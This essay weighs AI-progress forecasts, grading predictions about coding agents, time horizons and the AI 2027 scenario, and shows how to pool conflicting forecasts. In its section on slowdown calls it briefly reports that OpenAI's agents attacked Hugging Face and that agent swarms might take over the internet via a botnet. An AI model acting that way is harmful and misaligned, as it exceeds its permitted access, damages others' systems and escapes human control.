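In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a sort of mid-level engineer. He named no test for this, but a description by Karpathy, an experienced user of coding agents, suggests that he was too early. In January 2026 Karpathy compared the agents' mistakes to those of a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). Later in 2025 Zuckerberg also guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's internal projects. Checking this would require a figure from Meta, but it is plausible because AI was writing about half the code at Anthropic by October 2025.

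### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. It defined this as doing well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and by its own measurements it met the goal on time.

The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may receive. People had to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. This doesn't disqualify it, because human interns need help too, and OpenAI had promised only a system that works under direction. But tasks of a few days are longer than any in that group. OpenAI's two October figures for unaided success on shorter tasks were 46% and 35%. A METR-style curve through them gives about 17% for a task of 24 working hours, or three days.

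That is a long extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that the intern finishes roughly one in six of its typical assignments alone. Managers would disagree about whether that is good enough. Because OpenAI did not set a minimum success rate in October 2025, outsiders for now have to accept its judgement of whether it succeeded.

### What happened to the sceptics' predictions?

In October 2025, Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" and predicted a "decade of agents". In November he still did about 80% of his programming by hand and 20% with agents, and in December the proportions reversed. The Decoder quotes him as saying that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month, and that this was the biggest change in how he worked in about two decades of programming.

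He later went further, saying in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) that agents had barely worked before December. He had asked one to build a video analysis dashboard, and it finished in 30 minutes without his help. He said the same task would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

The Decoder calls this a complete reversal, which goes too far. Karpathy changed his mind about whether coding agents were useful, but his forecast was that agents would need a decade to become something like an employee. In January he still complained that they made wrong assumptions without checking them, didn't ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He also thought they needed human judgement and taste. His forecast runs until about 2035, but agents improved within two months in areas where he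 had found them badly lacking, so it is probably somewhat less likely than before that they will need the full decade.

When coding agents crossed the threshold also depends on the user, since Willison was already happy with them in October. Karpathy's projects were unusually difficult, so agents may not have been good enough for them until December.

Marcus made a prediction with an earlier deadline, that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Taylor judged this correct and thought that AI could perhaps manage one, a test of reading comprehension. By that count, AI fell well short of Marcus's limit, but we can learn little from such a cautious limit about how fast AI was improving. Marcus also told Newport that the technology behind today's agents would never deliver what their makers promised, which is harder to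 test because there is no date on which it could be confirmed.

### Optimists who predicted something measurable

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so his prediction came true months early at that success rate. It was too optimistic for an 80% success rate, at which the best horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam's converted figure of nearly nine hours for the autumn's models suggests that models reached eight hours at the 80% rate a few months late.

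The end of 2026 is still a few weeks away, but two of the predictions for it that Taylor collected already look wrong. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, expected that by then AI would probably do any job on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than a person. OpenAI's agents still fail to finish most four-to-eight-hour assignments alone, even on the kind of tasks their makers know best. The researcher known as Davidad guessed that AI would probably close the loop of recursive self-improvement on algorithms by December 2026. There is no agreed test for whether the loop is closed, but METR's study of Anthropic counts against his prediction, since the key stages of training still needed people.

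### AI 2027, graded by the people who wrote it

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the first year of the *AI 2027* scenario with what had happened, and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At a pace of 50%, events would take twice as long as in the scenario.

The individual results varied a great deal:

| Measure | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
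| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from a starting point of 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Two different trajectories | 66% or 104% of the predicted pace |

Seven of the project's 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Averaging all 15 puts progress at 75% of the predicted pace, and the median is 84%. To keep computing power from dominating, the group first averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. This method seems right, because the scenario is mainly about what AI can do with its computing power. The group also deserves credit for choosing it, since it makes the predictions look less accurate.

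Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the pace shows how much the choice matters:

$$\text{actual wait} = \frac{\text{wait in the scenario}}{\text{pace}}$$

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from August 2027 to December 2028. The AI Futures Project preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

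A pace of 65% is also close to what Kokotajlo, the lead author, already expected. Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but that median had moved to 2028 by publication. Counting from publication to the middle of each year, he expected 39 months where the scenario had 27, which implies a pace of 69%. By this measure, his median did well in its first year, even though the published scenario was too fast.

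Self-grading is a bigger problem for the time horizon forecast. Progress was 66% as fast as the group's published graph predicted, but the graph contained an error. Compared with a central trajectory from the group's model, the figure was 104%. Readers in April 2025 could only have used the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the public forecast.

The AI Futures Project gave its lowest grade to AI's effect on the speed of research, which it scored at 17% of the predicted pace, according to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts. The group explained that it had overestimated this effect at the start of 2025, before METR's trial showed developers working more slowly with AI. By late 2025, the effect had reached about the size the group originally thought it was in early 2025. The low score therefore reflects a wrong starting point more than a lack of progress. In the same exchange, the group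 also noted that revenue had moved further ahead of its prediction since the grading, so a later overall grade would probably have been higher.

The scenario's descriptions did better than its numbers, but descriptions are easier to grade generously. The group predicted that coding agents would begin to transform programming in 2025, and later called this "fairly accurate" because of Claude Code's revenue. Its most impressive success was predicting that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants for jobs like ordering food, but that the agents would be unreliable and few people would use them. This describes ChatGPT agent better than Weil's prediction did. The group was wrong about competition. It expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated that the lead was two months at most.

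The scenario predicted that AI would make research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the group's November estimate for Anthropic was 1.7 times. A central version of the scenario's model also predicted that agents would by then complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success. Naam's figure of nearly nine hours is 3.7 doublings short of that, or 15 months at the recent pace. If both estimates are about right, AI has sped up research almost as much as predicted without being able to handle such long projects.

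### The results together

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benioff, September 2024 | A billion agents with Salesforce's customers (a goal) | September 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Not checkable |
| Weil, early 2025 | ChatGPT does things in the real world for its users | End of 2025 | Met on time as a product; missed as everyday use |
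| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Not checkable; probably too early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Met late at Anthropic; missed elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not checkable |
| Marcus, 2025 | No AI solves more than four of ten hard tasks | End of 2025 | Met on time |
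| Zuckerberg, 2025 | AI writes most code for some Meta projects | Late 2026 | Not checkable without Meta's figures |
| Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models work autonomously for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Met on time at 50% success; probably late at 80% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | Met on time, by its own measure |
| Mostaque, 2025 | AI probably beats people at any computer job | End of 2026 | Missed, barring a surprise |
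| Davidad, 2025 | AI probably closes the self-improvement loop | December 2026 | Missed, barring a surprise |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents need about a decade | About 2035 | Not yet due |

### Too early, or wrong?

The optimists were mostly right about coding, but too early. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true at Anthropic, and agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled in six months. It is less clear whether the optimists were right about other work. Coding agents can test their own work, and their developers are programmers who notice what needs fixing. An agent that books a hotel has to use a website designed for people, and may get only one attempt before it spends somebody's money.

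There are some signs of progress outside coding. According to Business Today, Anthropic's study found that the company's lawyers were processing more contracts, its accounts staff were processing more invoices, and its salespeople were closing more deals. But a company growing that quickly would have more of all three anyway. Salesforce's billions of completed tasks are better evidence that businesses use agents for customer service and sales, although a "task" might be very small.

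Even for coding, it matters whether delays grow with the length of the forecast. Amodei gave at most six months for a result that took 14 to 18, or 2.3 to 3 times as long. At 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, its events would take about 1.5 times as long. If delays scale this way, events that an optimist expects in three years will take between four and a half and nine. If optimists are instead usually about a year late however far ahead they predict, the same events will take four years. Two cases are too few to tell which is right, and the difference is large for executives' predictions about 2028.

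The choice of predictions also makes optimists look worse than they are as a group. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten had expected too much of AI. Taylor suggests this is because people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be the ones who expect AI to be impressive. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey, who all answered the same questions about 2025, overestimated AI's performance on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated AI revenue.

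For example, suppose 100 people predict when an event will happen, half guess too early and half too late, and newspapers quote only the ten earliest dates because those make the best headlines. Every famous prediction will then be too early, even though the group as a whole has no bias.

Deadlines also skew the sample. A prediction that something will happen "within a year" can fail by 2026, but a prediction that it won't happen before 2035 can't be confirmed until then, though it could be proved wrong sooner. A count made in 2026 therefore includes many failed short-term predictions from optimists and hardly any long-term ones from sceptics.

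## Do experts' tone and interests tell us how far to trust them?

The tone of a forecast is almost no guide to whether its date is right. An "optimist" about AI can be someone who expects it to improve quickly or someone who expects it to do good, and many people are only one of the two. Paul Christiano and Mark Zuckerberg both expect very capable AI soon, but Christiano fears it and Zuckerberg is spending billions to build it first.

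Financial interest is a better reason for doubt, since many of the people who give the earliest dates run AI companies or invest in them. But interest can't fully explain those dates, because most people who work in the AI industry seem to forecast much as economists and academics do. The forecasts that differ come mainly from the companies' leaders.

### Fast or slow, hopeful or afraid

Eli Lifland and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, both expect a major milestone around 2027. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, while Aschenbrenner is deciding what to invest in.

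| Who | How fast? | Hope or fear? |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence "in sight" | Mostly hope |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI around 2027–2028 | Mostly interested in the investments |
| Altman | Progress accelerates again in 2027 | Both, with changing emphasis |
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" likely by mid-2028, if scaling continues | Both; wants to slow down but not stop |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Fear; want a pause |
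| Christiano | 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Fear |
| LEAP's experts | AGI around 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | 57.5% expect a positive effect on the US |
| LEAP's public | Eight-hour software tasks in 2037 | 42.0% expect a positive effect on the US |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic change over decades | Neither; they see a normal technology |

The LEAP percentages come from the spring 2026 survey, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Superforecasters were the most hopeful, at 69.8%. They also gave the earliest date for eight-hour software tasks, followed by the experts and then the public. On that question, the groups that expected faster progress also expected more good from it. People at the AI Futures Project also expect fast progress, but they dread it.

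Feelings were also more mixed than the overall answers suggest. Among the experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The public was almost as pessimistic about relationships (66.7%) but much less optimistic about problem-solving (48.6%).

### From warning to asking for a slowdown

Amodei already sounded alarmed in January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on his essay about the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. That summer, he and many others in the industry began asking for ways to slow down.

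On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It later reached 1,324 signatures, and Willison names Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

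The letter is weak evidence about timelines. Its signers probably take recursive self-improvement seriously, but someone who gave it a 10% chance by 2030 could sensibly have signed. We also can't tell from the signatures what most employees think, since Anthropic alone had 5,300 staff by September.

People at these companies can also want a slowdown and still build as fast as they can. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that every company might prefer that they all slow down, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Continuing to build is therefore poor evidence that their fear is insincere.

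*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) said that companies must slow down how fast they improve AI's capabilities. In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Yet he also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Both predictions depend on fast progress, so a reader who doubts his timeline should give both less weight.

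Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

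In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws on 30 November to limit the pace, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude. The waits would then total 84 days, whereas Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

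Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He and Amodei expect fast progress on fairly similar timescales, but they disagree mostly about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe.

### Altman, twelve days apart

On 19 November, Business Today reported that Altman strongly opposed a gradual handover of control to AI. He said it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. On 1 December, he described a "new renaissance" while on stage with the head of Amazon's cloud business. Their companies were announcing a joint service that would send their engineers to help customers use AI, according to Business Standard.

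Altman forecast rapid progress both times, and the occasions easily explain the difference in tone. He had also expressed both attitudes in one October interview, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. "We have not solved alignment," he said, but he also thought AI could eventually contribute to cures for all diseases.

His November warning is harder to reconcile with what he told Forbes earlier in the year. Agarwal (2026), in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, reports that Altman ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. An AI running one company is much less than an AI running the world, but if it ran the company well, competitors would feel pressure to do the same, and his November warning was partly about such pressure. Altman may have changed his mind about what he wants AI to do,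 but we can't infer from that when AI could do it.

### What forecasters stand to gain

AI companies spend enormous sums before they earn them back, so they need investors who expect very large profits. In early 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking another $100 billion at a valuation of $830 billion, according to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*. That valuation was more than 60 times its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. An executive who predicted that agents would stay unreliable until 2040 would have had trouble raising money at that valuation.

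Bold claims about agents can also lift a company's shares and help it sell agents. Salesforce's shares jumped after Marc Benioff set his goal of a billion agents.

Warnings can serve the same purpose, because saying that a product might take over the internet implies that it is powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the suspicion that the essay was a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chose to take Amodei at his word. Rules that slow everybody down could also protect the companies already in front. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused him of hype and regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit his own company) because of his warnings.

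Aschenbrenner's 167-page letter to investors, dated 28 November 2026, ties a forecast to money most directly. He predicts AGI around 2027 or 2028 and expects Anthropic to become one of the world's most profitable companies by the end of 2027. He is pessimistic about Nvidia because he thinks AI will learn to design chips cheaply, making the company's engineering expertise less valuable. Mint reports that he also expects robots to make asteroid mining profitable by the early 2030s, which could lower the price of gold. Renaissance paintings should hold their value better because their supply is fixed.

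If Aschenbrenner's fund has invested to match these views, he gains when other people adopt them and loses money if he is wrong. That risk makes the letter better evidence of what he believes than a conference speech would be. But the fund's results will be a poor test of his date for AGI. Its early returns were substantial because the AI industry grew quickly, and that growth could continue whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048.

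### Why interests don't settle the matter

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't, such as how well their unreleased models perform. This knowledge is a good reason to listen to them about the next few months, but it helps much less with predictions about 2030, because those depend on models that nobody has built yet.

The sums that companies spend on AI show that they take early AGI seriously, but not that they think it more likely than not. Forbes India cites an estimate that big technology companies could put $500 billion into AI data centres and chips in 2026. If a data centre would return ten times its cost if AGI arrived by 2030, and nothing otherwise, it would break even at a 10% chance of AGI. In practice it would also earn money from ordinary AI services, so an even lower chance would justify building it.

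Personal sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He presumably meant what he said, though he could still be mistaken.

Altman's finances are less straightforward because he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though Forbes India put his other investments at about $3 billion. In November he called his lack of equity a mistake, largely because it had confused people, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Someone without equity can still want the influence that comes with running the company that builds AGI.

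Companies' sacrifices are worth checking in the same way. Altman told Fortune that he would make a decision "extremely against" investors' financial interest if safety required it, but that was a promise about a hypothetical case. OpenAI did give something up when it paused training, and when it suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it has to give something up, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice.

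Sceptics and independent forecasters have interests too. A professor who has argued for years that language models are a dead end would be embarrassed to admit being wrong, and some writers who criticise AI hype depend on paying subscribers. The AI Futures Project isn't selling AI, but it would probably get much less attention if it moved its dates to 2045. These interests are smaller than a share in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but people may be just as reluctant to give up a reputation.

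Knowing a person's interests also isn't much help in judging their argument, because the same competitive position can explain both support for a slowdown and opposition to it. A slowdown might protect the lead of Altman's company, which is near the front, but it might also help Musk's company catch up from further behind. Meta is behind as well, yet Zuckerberg saw no need for everyone to slow down, perhaps because Meta needs to move fast to catch up.

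### Do people in the industry forecast differently?

If financial interest strongly inflated forecasts, people who work in the AI industry should expect faster progress than economists or academics. LEAP's data allow a rough test of this. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

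At the study's 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 statistically significant differences. The extra 12 could reflect a few real differences, but chance could also explain them, because many of the comparisons involve the same people answering related questions. Either way, the result counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptical and industry staff are enthusiastic.

The test could easily have missed moderate differences, however, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. The uncertainty in the gap between two groups' average forecasts, its standard error, is

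$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical spread between experts and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the published figures imply a spread of about 15 percentage points. With 76 industry staff and 68 economists, the standard error is 2.5 points. A true gap of seven points would then show up as significant about four times in five, but a gap of four points only about one time in three. Since the median forecast was 18%, four points would not be trivial.

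A bigger limitation is that only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people LEAP originally targeted but 8% of those who responded. LEAP therefore shows fairly well that working somewhere in the AI industry doesn't change forecasts much, but it can't show that this also holds for people whose shares would make them rich if AGI arrived in 2028.

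AI company leaders' predictions differ from the panel's much more than the predictions of the panel's professions differ from one another. *Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares some of the leaders' statements with the panel's medians. Amodei said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. In August 2025, an X user predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Musk replied, "Your estimates are about right." LEAP's median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% over roughly the same period.

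That gap is too large to be a statistical accident. Leaders may exaggerate, or they may know more. The institute also quoted only four of them, and chose statements aggressive enough to make the contrast clear. Another possible cause involves neither dishonesty nor inside knowledge.

### Honest people who chose the same job

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2030. Half of those 100 take jobs at companies trying to build it, because they think it's the most important work in the world. Of the other 900, 5% take jobs there. The companies then employ 50 people who expect AGI by 2030 and 45 who don't. A survey would find that 53% of their staff expect it, compared with 10% of all the researchers, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.

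This self-selection should be strongest among founders, since few people would start a company to build AGI if they thought it was a century away. Amodei's career fits the pattern. He writes that he moved from biology to AI in 2014 because he was convinced that AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. So he believed in AI's potential years before he had a company to promote, though that doesn't make his predicted dates correct.

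Dishonesty and self-selection need different remedies. LEAP's payments for accuracy give someone who privately expects AGI in 2045 a reason not to say 2028, but they don't correct for people who took a job at an AI company because they sincerely expect AGI in 2028. Agreement among a company's staff is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them may have joined for the same reason.

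LEAP's respondents were also partly self-selected. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about AI, made up 14% of those LEAP targeted but 28% of those who responded. Reweighting the answers to correct for this made no meaningful difference. The economists' agreement with the computer scientists is less reassuring than it seems, because some of the economists had also chosen to study AI. LEAP found them through their papers on AI or at conferences about it.

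We can partly test whether a salary was shaping experts' views by looking at people who have left AI companies. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI and still expect AGI or something close to it within a few years, so their old salaries can't be the reason. But Aschenbrenner now has a fund that depends on similar beliefs, and whatever drew both men to OpenAI may still influence them.

LEAP could run a better test, because some of its members will change jobs while it is still surveying them. If members start giving earlier dates only after they join an AI company, the cause is probably inside information or pressure to agree. If they were already giving earlier dates than their colleagues before they joined, self-selection is more likely.

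## How can conflicting forecasts be combined into one judgement?

A reader who can't tell which forecaster is right will usually do better by combining their forecasts than by picking one at random. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) calls a crowd wise if its pooled judgement has a smaller expected squared error than the judgement of a randomly chosen member. This is a low standard, because a pooled forecast can meet it and still be worse than the best member's.

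The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down one question, with a date and a rule for settling it.
2. Leave out forecasts of other events.
3. Turn the remaining forecasts into probabilities for that date.
4. Give more weight to people and methods with a good record on similar questions.
5. Give less weight to forecasts that share data or assumptions.
6. Pool the probabilities.
7. Change each input in turn to see which one moves the answer most.

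The choice of question can affect a combined forecast more than the method used to combine the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that survey dates can shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is asked, even when the event is defined the same way. Changing the weights cannot fix a pool that mixes answers to different questions.

### Eight-hour software tasks by the end of 2030

Suppose the question is whether an AI model will succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by the end of 2030. Most of the famous forecasts can't be used directly, because they are about different events, such as OpenAI's automated researcher or Hassabis's AGI. But a forecast of a harder event can still set a minimum probability. Anyone who thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 should put the chance of a model reaching that 80% success rate by the end of 2030 well over 50%.

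LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, which can be used directly. The superforecasters' median year was 2028, which implies only that their chance by 2030 is above 50%, so the 75% used here is an illustration. The 95% for trend extrapolation is also an illustration, but it is easy to defend. Starting from METR's May 2026 figure, the trend would fall short of eight hours only if the doubling time averaged more than 40 months, nearly six times the longest METR has measured. The remaining 5% covers a very long halt, or nobody being able to measure the result.

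It seems reasonable to leave out 2037, the year given by LEAP's public sample. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

(Some forecasters give several dates, and a straight line between them is usually good enough. Alexander's 25% for AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2034, for example, work out at about 36% by the end of 2030.)

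The plain average of 50%, 75% and 95% is 73%. The main alternative is log-odds pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $p^*$ is the pooled probability, each $p_i$ is one forecast, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 1, 3 to 1 and 19 to 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the cube root of 1 × 3 × 19, or about 3.85 to 1, which is a probability of 79%.

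Odds are useful because they measure how much evidence it takes to change a belief. Moving from 95% to 99%, for example, takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by more than five. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that if all the experts started from the same belief, averaging their log-odds gives the conclusion of an imaginary expert whose evidence was of average strength. Averaging the probabilities themselves has no such interpretation. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always sub-optimal, because no body of information would lead anyone to it.

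Log-odds pooling can give too much influence to whoever is most certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites tests in which the method did very well on real data, but also gives the example of pooling 0.1% with 50%, which produces about 3%, compared with a plain average of 25%. If the person who said 0.1% was merely overconfident, 3% is a very poor estimate. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the olympiad gold it went on to win, so overconfidence is a real danger with AI questions. A crude safeguard is to treat any forecast below 5% as 5% and any above 95% as 95%, which raises the pooled forecast in the example from 3% to 19%.

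There is a good case for giving the trend double weight, because panels have tended to underestimate AI on similar benchmark questions and haven't beaten simple extrapolation. That raises the result from 79% to 85%. The table shows how other changes would affect the 79%.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average instead of log-odds pooling | 73% |
| Double weight on the trend | 85% |
| Experts at 35% or 65%, instead of 50% | 76% or 83% |
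| Superforecasters at 60% or 90%, instead of 75% | 75% or 85% |
| Trend at 80% or 99%, instead of 95% | 70% or 87% |

The probability assigned to the trend matters most, so a reader with limited time will find it more useful to study what could stop the growth for years than to decide which experts to trust. By December 2026 there was also evidence that LEAP's members didn't have in the spring. If Naam's converted figure of nearly nine hours is right, AI has already reached the milestone. This makes 85% the most believable of the three pooled results, and it may well be too low.

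### Ten executives are not ten witnesses

If ten people each forecast 60% from different evidence, someone with all their evidence could be much more confident than 60%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain that an average misses this because each forecast combines its author's own evidence with a starting belief they all share, and averaging counts that shared belief repeatedly. Forecasters often correct for this by "extremizing", or moving the combined forecast further from the starting belief. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small adjustment is more likely to help than to hurt.

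But Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that the case for pushing the pooled probability toward 0 or 1 weakens when experts share information, and that sometimes it should move the other way. AI forecasters share a great deal of information, since they read the same METR charts and many of them talk to each other.

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives a simple correction. If $n$ equally good forecasters have a correlation of $r$ between each pair, together they are worth

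$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. With ten executives and a correlation of 0.6, that is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more executives hardly helps, because the number can never exceed $1/r$, which here is 1.67. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) makes the same point about shared errors, which remain however many experts one adds.

The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, because executives have given too few probabilities for anyone to calculate one. It seems plausible for people who run similar companies, see similar internal results and chose the work for similar reasons. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for ordinary human forecasters, at which ten people are worth between 2.7 and 5.3 independent forecasters.

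If a reader starts at 50% and ten independent, well-calibrated executives all say 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are 4¹⁰, more than a million to one. If the ten count as only 1.6 independent opinions, the combined probability is about 90%. Kahn's model also has a coefficient for overconfidence. A reader who thinks the executives' statements are twice as strong as their evidence would multiply the combined log odds by 0.5, which lowers the probability to 75%, below the 80% that each executive gave.

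The same formula, again starting from 50%, applies to the forecasts for eight-hour tasks. Averaging the log-odds gives 79% and assumes a correlation of 1, meaning that the three forecasts contain no separate evidence. A correlation of 0.6 would give 86%, and complete independence would give 98%. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both answered a question about METR's measurements, and the trend also comes from METR, so an estimate near the lower end is safer.

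One can apply this idea without an exact correlation by grouping forecasts according to their main source of evidence, pooling the forecasts in each group, and counting each group once. For example, the AI Futures Project and anyone else who moved their forecasts to 2027 because of METR's study of Anthropic belong in one group.

### Work hours in 2030

One deployment question is whether generative AI will assist at least 18% of US work hours in 2030. LEAP's median expert forecast a share of 18%, so the experts' probability is 50%.

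The trend is much less helpful here. AI assisted about 4.1% of work hours in late 2024, and the play-money market's forecast for 2027 is just under 10%. Adding the same number of percentage points over the next three years gives about 16% in 2030, while multiplying by the same factor gives about 24%. These results fall on opposite sides of 18%, and the 2027 figure is itself a forecast. As an illustration, the chance of exceeding 18% could be put at 60%. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that organisations change slowly might put it at 25%, which is also illustrative.

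Equal log-odds pooling of 50%, 60% and 25% gives 44%. The trend should not get double weight this time, because the scored forecasts included no question about work hours and there is no long series of measurements to extend. Executives' knowledge of unreleased models is also less useful here, since the answer depends on what millions of employers and workers do. Economists who study how firms adopt technology deserve more weight than they would on a benchmark question. But without track records to compare, equal weights are a sensible default. Kahn mentions the prevailing view that simple averages usually beat more complex models, which need more data than human experts normally provide.

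The weights make little difference. Doubling the weight on the trend gives 48%, and doubling the weight on the slow view gives 39%. The threshold matters far more, since the typical expert's probability would have been 75% if the question had asked about 9% of work hours.

Better agents would make a high share more likely, but probably not by much. Suppose a reader gives the 18% threshold a 50% chance if AI masters eight-hour tasks by 2030 and a 20% chance if it doesn't. With a 79% chance of mastery, the overall probability is 0.79 × 50% + 0.21 × 20%, or about 44%. With an 85% chance, it is about 46%, so the choice of how to pool the capability forecasts changes the answer by only about two points.

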